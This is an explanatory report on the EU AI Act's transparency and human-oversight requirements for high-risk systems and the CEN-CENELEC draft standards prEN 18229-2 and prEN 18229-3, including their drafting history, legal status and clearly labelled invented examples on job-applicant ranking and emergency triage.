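# The CEN-CENELEC standards on transparency and human oversight under the EU AI Act

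## How the standards are made and where they stand

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes heavier duties for systems that pose more risk, with the heaviest applying to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or migration control, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under an EU law listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital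 or an employer, is a deployer.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use the output properly, and to supply instructions for use. Article 14 requires them to build the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrotechnical subjects, are writing those standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The draft on transparency has the number prEN 18229-2 and the draft on human oversight the number prEN 18229-3. (The prefix prEN marks a draft European standard, FprEN a final draft and EN a published standard.)

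### From request to presumption of conformity

The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal order in which the European Commission sets out which legal requirements the standards must cover. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including record-keeping, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. Experts, who join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, then write the text in smaller groups. Working group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, is responsible for the transparency and oversight drafts. Commission officials attend as counsellors to notice early when a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text.

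Before a draft goes out for public comment, the Commission checks whether it could qualify for legal effect. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials confirmed at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 that they would do this for every standard in the request. After the Commission checked the committee's cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

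Next, CEN sends the draft for public enquiry to its members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including several outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. These bodies comment and vote. Anyone else in a member country may also comment through the national body by its deadline, which can be earlier than the European one. Approval depends on both the number of members voting in favour and their weight by population. The working group then resolves the comments, and the members normally vote again on the finished text, in what is called the formal vote. If this vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

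After a standard is published, the Commission reviews the text against the Act and cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal only if the two properly match. A system that complies with the standard gains a presumption of conformity only after this citation. Authorities must then assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard, determines how far the presumption reaches by matching the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. The Commission cannot cite a standard that lacks this annex. The preamble to the Commission's amended request restates the rule in Article 40 of the Act that the presumption extends only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a cited standard, or the cited part of one, covers. A provider therefore has to read the table before relying on the text.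 If Annex ZA of the transparency standard matched the clauses to only some paragraphs of Article 13, a provider who followed every clause would still have to prove compliance with the remaining paragraphs by other means. In CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the enquiry draft of the logging standard in the same series, Annex ZA is one page long. It is labelled "informative", which means it contains no requirements of its own, although the foreword makes it an integral part of the document.

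Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, are voluntary. A provider can use other evidence to show that its system satisfies Articles 13 and 14. But some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, only if it applies harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product counts as a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. A gap in their coverage of either transparency or human oversight would therefore remove the option.

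### Texts from ISO and IEC

JTC 21 can use international standards as well as write its own. Under the Vienna Agreement with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), CEN can cite international standards in its own or adopt them whole. CENELEC has a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement, with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC run an AI subcommittee, SC 42, and JTC 21's tasks include identifying and adopting SC 42's standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

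CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard after it is published or while it is being developed. In the winter of 2025–26 they put ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on AI management systems, to enquiry for direct adoption. ISO/IEC 24970, on event logging in AI systems, is a parallel project led by SC 42, and its text goes through the international and European stages at the same time.

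The Commission prefers international standards only where they fit the Act. In its view, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC therefore do not intend ISO/IEC 42001 to carry a presumption of conformity, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for the quality management system. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that by September 2024 JTC 21 had also declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

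JTC 21 wrote the logging part of prEN 18229, but the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 is one of its three normative references, so content from that standard counts among its requirements. The other two references are JTC 21's standards on risk management and quality management. A provider who wants to comply with the logging part will need all four documents.

### Drafting since 2023

The Commission issued its request, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC missed its April 2025 deadline. The amended request, M/613, followed in June 2025 with an August deadline, which they also missed, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

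JTC 21 at first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework", work item JT021008. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards register, still describes the early scope as high-level requirements for trustworthy AI in general, with a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, sectors or applications. A comment period on that project closed on 12 November 2024. In 2025 the committee split the framework into Part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, on accuracy and robustness.

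It also approved narrower scopes for both parts, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. The scopes no longer include the method of adaptation or the words "high-level", but they still cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on the named subjects. This helps anyone who has to check a system against the text, since a high-level framework would have left much of the detail to later documents.

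Because of the delays, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, adopted measures on 14–16 October 2025 meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group was to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then pass them to the working groups for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry vote could go to publication without a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that JTC 21 then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts work on immediately after publication.

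Some experts in the working groups had concerns about these decisions. The November newsletter does not describe the concerns, but it reports that the chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. Ordinarily, a national body that finds a flaw at enquiry can expect an answer before the text becomes final. The experts may have worried that the shortened procedure would let a flawed clause reach publication and, if the Commission cites it, carry a presumption of conformity until the next version replaces it.

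CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said the working groups would still see each draft and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission supported the decisions and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Complaints that the process is not open enough have continued, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is the latest call for change.

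Work on prEN 18229 then moved quickly. In December 2025 the committee planned to open the enquiry on Part 1 on 23 January 2026 and on Part 2 on 11 February. That month the editor of Part 1 circulated a revised text with answers to the comments so far. Experts who disagreed with an answer had until 4 January to ask for reconsideration, and the group went through their requests on 7 and 9 January. The deadline for Part 2 was 27 January, and the meetings were on 28 and 30 January. According to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, the final working group version of Part 1 then went to the Commission, and Part 2 was about to follow.

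The January enquiry did not open. Instead, the committee divided the series again. On 11 March 2026, the first day of an online JTC 21 plenary, the Serbian register recorded a new project, Part 3, titled "Transparency and human oversight". Presumably logging was to stand alone as Part 1 while accuracy and robustness remained Part 2. The arrangement had changed again by July, when Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, issued *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). This list has logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no entry for accuracy and robustness.

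The entry in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives no reason for the division. Judging by the dates, the committee may have wanted to let logging go ahead without waiting for the other subjects, but this is a guess. The division can confuse readers of anything written before the spring of 2026, in which "Part 2" means accuracy and robustness, and the transparency requirements are in Part 1.

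| Subject | Part at the end of 2025 | Part since mid-2026 | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1 | 1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 2 | No entry in the Luxembourg list | Due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |

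### The quality management standard as a test of the route

One standard from the request, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets requirements for the quality management system that providers must have under Article 17 of the Act. Working group 2 agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the draft failed the enquiry, which ran until 22 January 2026. It had too little support both by number of members and when votes were weighted by population. National bodies and other commenters submitted 1,288 comments.

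The project editor prepared an answer to each comment, and the group set aside five days in London, from 2 to 6 March, for the answers that experts still disputed. The shortcut of October 2025 applies only after a positive enquiry, so the standard still had to go through the formal vote. It passed the vote, which closed on 11 June, and CEN and CENELEC published the text in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

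EN 18286 therefore went from the end of a failed enquiry to the presumption of conformity in less than nine months, so a bad result at enquiry doesn't mean a standard should be abandoned. The standards on transparency and human oversight are unlikely to move as quickly, though. People who write standards know quality management well, and the EN 18286 draft had an annex matching its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Oversight of AI has no model that old to build on. EN 18286 also did not test the shortcut, because it never qualified for it.

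The text also changed between the enquiry and the vote. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives two versions of the scope. The enquiry draft covered the definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement of a quality management system at any organisation that provides AI systems. The later version omits "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. Since even the scope can change after an enquiry, providers should be careful about basing compliance work on the exact wording of the prEN 18229 drafts.

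### Current status and legal deadlines

Part 1, on logging, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 listed in CEN's record. The record lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date.

Part 3, on human oversight, is now a separate project. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's start date as 29 May 2026. DIN published the English draft on 7 August, priced from €105.20, and took comments until 7 October.

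The progress of Part 2, on transparency, is less clear. The Luxembourg list showed it as under development in July, and on 21 October European Parliament Research still listed every standard in the request except EN 18286 as under development. That label covers everything from a working draft to a text awaiting its final vote, and neither source shows whether the enquiry on Part 2 has begun.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, partly because the standards were late, according to its recitals. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed applying the rules only once standards and other support tools were available, but Parliament and Council chose fixed dates. The duties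 in Articles 13 and 14 will therefore bind providers from those dates even if the standards are not finished.

The timing could be tight for Annex III systems. If Part 3 moved from the end of its enquiry to citation as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission would cite it around July 2027, some five months before the deadline. The forecast for Part 1 is slower, with a year between enquiry and publication, and EN 18286 needed another three months after publication to be cited. On that timetable, the presumption of conformity for human oversight would take effect in about November 2027, leaving providers a few weeks to use it before the deadline. Part 2 may well come later still. All of these dates would be earlier if the enquiry were positive and the formal vote were skipped.

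Products in Annex I have eight more months, but further standards are also planned for them. The EU's amending regulation requires the Commission to request standardisation documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. According to its recitals, these documents should build on the AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, so any delay to prEN 18229 could delay them too.

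The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

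## The transparency standard and what a provider must tell users

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and ..." (European Commission, *Article 13*). Deployers are the organisations that use these systems. The Act sets no fixed level of transparency, but the type and degree must be enough for the provider and the deployer to meet their other duties, such as the deployer's duty to monitor the system in use. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, evaluate its functionality and understand its strengths and limitations.

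The provider must also supply instructions for use, in digital form or otherwise. These must contain concise, complete, correct and clear information that is relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. A manual that satisfies an engineer can therefore fall short if the deployer is a school or personnel department whose staff cannot follow it.

Article 50 also covers transparency, but according to the European Commission it concerns telling the public when they are dealing with an AI system or seeing certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes.

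### The minimum contents of the instructions

Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents of the instructions, some of which are required for every high-risk system. The provider must identify itself and state the system's intended purpose. It must give the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, including the accuracy metrics, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. It must also warn of circumstances in which proper use or foreseeable misuse may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions also cover the human oversight measures under Article 14, the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance.

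Other items are conditional. A provider reports three of them only "when appropriate": performance for specific persons or groups, specifications for the input data, and information about the training, validation and testing data. It describes the system's technical means of explaining its output "where applicable", and its logging mechanisms "where relevant". It lists planned changes to the system only if it had determined them by the time of the first conformity assessment.

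Article 13 gives no test for deciding whether a condition applies. Performance by group matters for a tool that ranks job applicants, but a system that predicts faults in a gas network may have no groups to compare. Providers whose products fall between these cases have to make a judgement, and an authority may later disagree. A standard could help a good deal by specifying when each conditional item becomes compulsory.

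### The request and the public record of prEN 18229-2

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests one or more harmonised standards on "transparency and information provisions for users of AI systems". The "users" here are the organisations called deployers in the Act. Every standard requested in the decision must contain specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance with the Act and, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for assessing whether a system meets them.

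In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, expects the standard to define all the information needed for Article 13, including how the system works, what could create risks, and what deployers need to know to oversee and correct it. According to the brief, a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

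According to the scope published by CEN, prEN 18229-2 provides "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems". It is not specific to any sector and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its intended users are therefore mainly providers, though deployers will read the instructions that providers write with its help.

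Since the scope includes requirements, the standard at least passes JRC's first test. The scope does not show which items of Article 13(3) the draft covers, how it treats the conditional ones, or whether it refers to any international standard. No table of contents or sample pages are public, although both are available for the logging part. ETUC notes that confidentiality rules apply to all of JTC 21's ongoing projects and directs readers who want details to their national standards body. A short description in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, adds little to the scope except that the draft helps organisations to build in transparency throughout a system's life cycle.

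The finished text may be easier to obtain. According to the Commission's request, people may ask for harmonised standards under the EU's rules on access to documents. The request cites a Court of Justice judgment of 5 March 2024, which recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

### The international taxonomy

JTC 21 already has one published standard on transparency, EN ISO/IEC 12792, which is a taxonomy of the information that someone might disclose about an AI system. SC 42 prepared it in collaboration with JTC 21. CEN approved it in August 2025, and it became a European standard that November with no change to the international text (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2025). The national standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it.

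The taxonomy sorts information elements into four levels:

- **Context** covers the system's social and environmental setting, including labour practices, consumer needs and environmental disclosures.
- **System** covers the product as a whole: its intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended and precluded uses, inputs and outputs, logging, and performance. The provider's governance and its risk and quality management also belong here.
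- **Model** covers the inner workings, such as the type of technology, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, the hardware and the computational cost.
- **Dataset** covers where the data came from, their properties, biases and limitations, how someone prepared them and who maintains them.

Different organisations can document different levels. A company that builds a product on an openly released general-purpose model can refer to the developer's documentation for the model level and write its own account of the product's recommended and precluded uses. It can leave out the developer's list of uses if that list is irrelevant to the product. This would help providers of high-risk systems that incorporate somebody else's model, though under Article 13 they remain responsible for complete and correct instructions.

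The intended audiences are partners in the supply chain, customers, users, regulators and society at large. A customer might use the information to decide whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor to assess whether it meets a set of requirements. One clause discusses how needs differ between roles, and two annexes give examples of roles and of disclosure templates. Article 13 has a much narrower audience, since the instructions it requires are for deployers. A provider who disclosed every element in the taxonomy would probably give a hospital far more than it could use, and might fail the requirement to be concise.

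### Why a taxonomy is not enough

The shared list of elements in EN ISO/IEC 12792 helps people to mean the same thing by "functional limitations" or "data provenance", but it does not oblige anyone to disclose them. Clause 5.3 describes the elements as useful to consider in at least some cases, and gives reasons for leaving some out. A company may withhold source code because it is proprietary. A contract may prevent it from naming the funder of a dataset, and privacy concerns may weigh against revealing what it paid data labellers. There may also be no similar systems to compare with.

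The clause also lets an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of each element and define the level of transparency that its use case needs. This is reasonable in a document that covers every kind of AI system worldwide, but it would not work for Article 13, which does not let a provider omit the accuracy level or the known risks on the grounds that disclosure is expensive. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), the draft that went to a vote that year, lists no separate clause on such constraints in its contents. If anything, the final version is more explicit about the organisation's freedom to choose.

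EN ISO/IEC 12792 and Article 13 also differ in their concept of transparency. Under the standard, a system is transparent when appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. A provider could publish accurate information on every level of the standard's taxonomy and still leave a recruiter unable to tell what a score of 71 means.

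EN ISO/IEC 12792 cannot create a presumption of conformity in its present form because it has no Annex ZA. The European edition adds only a foreword and an endorsement notice to the international text. The introduction describes the standard's taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards, including regional ones.

JRC took a similar view in 2024, while the taxonomy was still a draft. It said that if the published version covered all the elements the Act requires, including those on risks to individuals and society, JTC 21 could concentrate on adding concrete requirements. JRC wanted these to define the scope and structure of providers' documents, and the objectives and criteria for producing them. A European standard built this way would have to specify which elements are compulsory for high-risk systems, and remove the option of omitting them because of cost. It would also need a way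 to check that deployers understand the resulting documents.

### Logs and the deployer's view of a running system

Instructions for use describe a system as the provider tested it. To see how the system is behaving on their own data six months later, deployers such as employers and hospitals need logs, the records of events that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to generate automatically. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the logs serve to detect risks and significant modifications, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

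prEN 18229-1, the logging draft, follows these purposes closely. Its table of contents, which CEN has made public, groups the events to log into classes. One class is "Events for supporting deployer in monitoring system operation". The others cover events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events for post-market monitoring. Only the first class names the deployer, but a deployer who suspects a hazard would presumably want the records of hazardous situations too. The public sample ends among the definitions, so the individual events in each class are not public.

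A separate clause, 6.2, covers instructions for use and, judging by the page numbers, takes up less than a page. A provider writing the instructions would therefore have to read the logging standard alongside the transparency standard, even though Article 13 is the legal basis for both sets of contents.

More detail comes from ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard among the draft's normative references. How much of it becomes binding on a provider who follows prEN 18229-1 depends on how the European clauses refer to it. The draft that CEN put to enquiry in November 2025 sorts the triggers for logging into three categories:

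- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring:** detection of unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, adversarial attacks and model drift (a gradual change in how the model performs).
- **Human oversight:** interventions by the people who supervise or use the system.

The international draft distinguishes between required and recommended log information, and has a clause on access for "AI users", its term for organisations or entities that use AI products or services. It goes well beyond a taxonomy because it contains requirements. But the choice of events to log remains partly open. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing the events. JRC did not expect an exhaustive list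 either. It suggested a minimum set of generally applicable data, such as timestamps, software versions and users' actions and decisions, with criteria for choosing the rest.

### An illustration: a tool that ranks job applicants

This example and its figures are invented. A provider sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for each vacancy. Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, so Article 13 applies. The provider tests the tool on 4,000 past applications, of which experienced recruiters had shortlisted 1,000. The tool places 860 of those 1,000 applicants in the top quarter of its ranking, a success rate of 86%.

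| Item in Article 13(3) | What the instructions for use could contain |
|---|---|
| (a) Provider | Name and contact details |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Ranking applications for office jobs before a recruiter reviews them; not for automatic rejection |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The 86% rate and how the provider measured it; lower accuracy on scanned documents; results of robustness and security tests |
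| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may lead to risks | Long career breaks can lower a score, which may disadvantage parents and carers |
| (b)(iv) Means of explaining the output | A display of the passages that most affected each score |
| (b)(v) Performance by group | 88% for applicants under 50 and 70% for those aged 50 or over |
| (b)(vi) Input and training data | Accepts applications in German and English; training data from two countries |
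| (b)(vii) Help with interpretation | Scores are comparable within one vacancy but not between vacancies |
| (c) Planned changes | Retraining every January, with a minimum success rate of 84% |
| (d) Human oversight measures | The recruiter can move any applicant up or down and checks those just below the cut-off |
| (e) Resources and maintenance | A current web browser; quarterly updates; expected lifetime of five years |
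| (f) Logs | How to export and read the record of scores, software versions and manual changes |

Of the 1,000 shortlisted people, 900 were under 50, and the tool found 790 of them. It found only 70 of the 100 who were 50 or over. An employer who saw only the overall rate and interviewed only the top quarter would miss 30% of the suitable older applicants, compared with about 12% of the younger ones. An employer who also saw the rate for each age group could tell its recruiters to read lower-ranked applications from older people too.

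*Transparency and Provision of Information*, from aai-institute, matches explainability techniques, which show how a system arrived at an output, to items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii). In the hiring example, a recruiter who sees from the explanation that a career break lowered an applicant's score can disregard it and move the applicant up. The log then records the change. If recruiters keep making the same correction, the employer has evidence of a problem to report to the provider.

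Even these fairly detailed instructions reflect choices that Article 13 leaves to the provider. The provider could have measured accuracy differently, or divided applicants at 40 instead of 50. The rate for older applicants is also based on only 100 people, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to mention this. A transparency standard could require a minimum sample size or a statement of uncertainty, and an assessor could check either by reading the instructions.

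## The human oversight standard, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amending regulation of July 2026 did not change the article's wording.

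### What Article 14 requires

Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Whichever it chooses, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

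- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes the overseer under Article 14 as someone who can step in at any time without having to take part in each decision. The paper contrasts this with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing and seems to require a person to take part in the decision itself. A clerk who approves every output without reading it would formally meet that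 requirement but oversee nothing. Someone with fewer cases to review and real power to intervene may protect people better.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

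### The Commission's request

The European Commission's June 2025 request has only two sentences on human oversight. The Commission asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14". If a standard omits a relevant requirement or covers it only in part, its Annex ZA must list what is missing.

In its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), the European Commission went into more detail. It asked for measures that would let users understand, monitor, interpret and assess the system's operation, and intervene in it. Where justified, the standards were also to define oversight measures for particular kinds of system. The 2025 request still refers to "specific requirements for vertical specifications" on oversight, meaning rules for particular sectors or uses, but the section it cites no longer contains any.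 The reference looks like a leftover from the earlier text.

JTC 21 has written prEN 18229-3 as a general standard. According to the scope published by CEN, it is mainly for providers, in any sector, as is the transparency draft. The same text has to apply to both a hospital and a gas network, so providers will have to work out much of what suits their own kind of system.

### What is public in the draft

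DIN sells the draft but publishes its contents list for free. Readers without the draft can only infer what a clause requires from its heading, its length and the part of Article 14 it seems to serve. The last column of the table is inferred this way because the official matching in Annex ZA is not public.

| Clause in CEN's draft | First page | Closest part of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Objectives | 13 | Article 14(2) |
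| 5.2 Risk-management integration | 13 | Articles 9 and 14(3) |
| 5.3 Human Oversight measure categories | 15 | Article 14(3) |
| 5.4 Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures | 19 | Article 14(3)(b) |
| 5.5 Automation bias and human factors | 21 | Article 14(4)(b) |
| 5.6 Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools | 21 | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| 5.7 Functional requirements for designated person intervention functions | 22 | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
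| 5.8 RBI systems — human oversight requirements | 24 | Article 14(5) |
| 6 Documentation | 26 | Articles 11 and 13 |

"RBI" stands for remote biometric identification, and the "designated person" is the person assigned to oversee the system. The scope covers both requirements and guidance. The introductory section "Verbal forms" presumably explains how to tell them apart, since standards normally use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

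The plan for the oversight text seems not to have changed when the series was renumbered. In February 2026, when oversight still belonged to Part 1, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) listed the topics expected in the text: risk management, technical implementation, measures for deployers, biometric identification and instructions for use. The August draft covers all of them.

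### Risk scenarios and the time to react

Clause 5.2 links oversight to the risk management system that Article 9 requires. Its first three headings are "Identification of risk scenarios", "Reaction timeframe" and "Selection and documentation of measures". A provider would presumably describe how the system could cause harm, work out how long a person has to prevent it, and then choose measures that are fast enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate but gives no unit for measuring this. Following the clause's order would make the requirement easier to apply, because an assessor could compare the time a measure takes with the time available.

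The next heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". A system that closes a valve within milliseconds of detecting a gas leak, for example, leaves no time for a person to intervene. The heading doesn't show whether the provider of such a system must add other protections or merely record why a person cannot intervene. Requiring only a record would be hard to reconcile with the Act, because Article 14 applies the words "when technically feasible" only to measures built into the system and does not exempt fast systems from oversight. One alternative is to limit in advance what the system may do. VDE says providers must build in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

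"Overload and conflict" probably deals with overseers who receive more alerts than they can handle, and perhaps with measures or instructions that contradict one another. The last heading in the clause, "Review of oversight assignments", could mean checking periodically who oversees the system, or checking how the provider has divided the measures between itself and the deployer.

### Three kinds of measure

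Clause 5.3 sorts measures into three categories. In the ordinary sense of the words, retrospective review means that people check outputs afterwards, alert-triggered intervention means that the system notifies someone when it detects a problem, and continuous monitoring means that someone watches all the time. The draft has about two pages on retrospective review and about one page on each of the other categories.

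Oversight through checks after the event has a basis in the Act's preamble. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, people should be able to ensure that a system's impacts are addressed over its whole lifecycle. If a weekly review reveals that a recruitment tool has been marking down applicants with career breaks, the employer can still invite them to interview while the post is open. Such a review does not help when the harm is immediate and permanent.

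None of the three headings describes approval of each output before it takes effect. This fits how *Constitutive vs. Corrective* interprets Article 14, although the clause may cover prior approval under its general heading.

### An illustration: ranking emergency patients

The system and all the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital uses a system that ranks patients by urgency when they arrive at its emergency department, which is one of the uses in Annex III. The most dangerous error is to rank a patient too low. Once a nurse has noticed the error, examining the patient and moving them up takes five minutes. The time needed to notice it depends on the kind of measure:

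- **Continuous monitoring:** a nurse watches the waiting room and the ranking, and notices within 3 minutes. Correction comes within 8 minutes of the error.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** sensors measure each patient's vital signs every 15 minutes, and the system alerts a nurse if they do not fit the rank. Correction comes within 20 minutes.
- **Retrospective review:** a senior nurse goes through the rankings every 4 hours. Correction comes within 245 minutes.

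A measure is fast enough if the correction comes before the harm.

| Patient ranked too low | Time before harm | Measures that are fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked airway | 4 minutes | None |
| Internal bleeding | 15 minutes | Continuous monitoring |
| Sepsis | 60 minutes | Continuous monitoring or alerts |
| Deep cut that needs stitches | 360 minutes | All three |

No one can correct the ranking in time for the patient with a blocked airway, so the provider needs a different protection, such as having the system send anyone who is struggling to breathe straight to treatment without ranking them. For the patient with internal bleeding, the hospital would have to pay for a nurse to keep watch day and night, unless the provider pays for better sensors to improve the alerts. If the sensors took a reading every 5 minutes, staff would correct the ranking within 10 minutes, which is fast enough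 for this patient too.

These results also depend on the workload. One nurse who spends five minutes on each alert can handle 12 an hour. If 15 arrive every hour, the queue grows by three an hour, and after three hours a new alert waits 45 minutes behind nine others. With the original sensors, the patient with sepsis then gets help after up to 65 minutes, which is too late. A provider who calculated the reaction time for a quiet night would have chosen a measure that is too slow when alerts are this frequent.

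Being fast enough is also only a minimum, because some heart attack patients have normal vital signs and would never trigger the alert. The draft may set out a different way to establish the reaction timeframe, but any method would need figures for how quickly staff notice errors, and the provider would have to get them from tests with real users.

### Measures left to the deployer

Only the hospital can supply the nurse on watch. Article 14 lets a provider rely on deployers' measures alone, so a provider may be tempted to sell a system with no built-in oversight measures and write in the instructions that staff must watch it at all times. Clause 5.4 seems designed to prevent this. It has a heading on the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and another called "Limitations on residual risk". Residual risk is the risk that remains after other protections are in place, so the clause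 probably limits how much of it a provider may leave for the deployer to control. It is unclear from the heading whether the limit is a number, a category of harm or a matter of judgement.

A third heading covers notifications that the deployer implements. In the example, the hospital might send the system's alerts to its own pagers. The provider would then have to specify how quickly an alert must arrive and who should receive it, because a ten-minute delay in the hospital's network would invalidate the calculation above.

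Deployers also have duties under Article 26. According to VDE, they must follow the instructions for use, assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and suspend its use if risks or malfunctions arise. A hospital with two nurses on duty at night should therefore find out how many people a system's oversight measures require before buying it.

### Automation bias and the interpretation of outputs

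The draft may go further than the Act on automation bias. Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of this bias, which a provider could try to achieve with an on-screen warning. Clause 5.5 of the draft has a heading on awareness and another on testing. A nurse who has read the warning may still accept a wrong rank at the end of a long shift, and only a test would show how often this happens.

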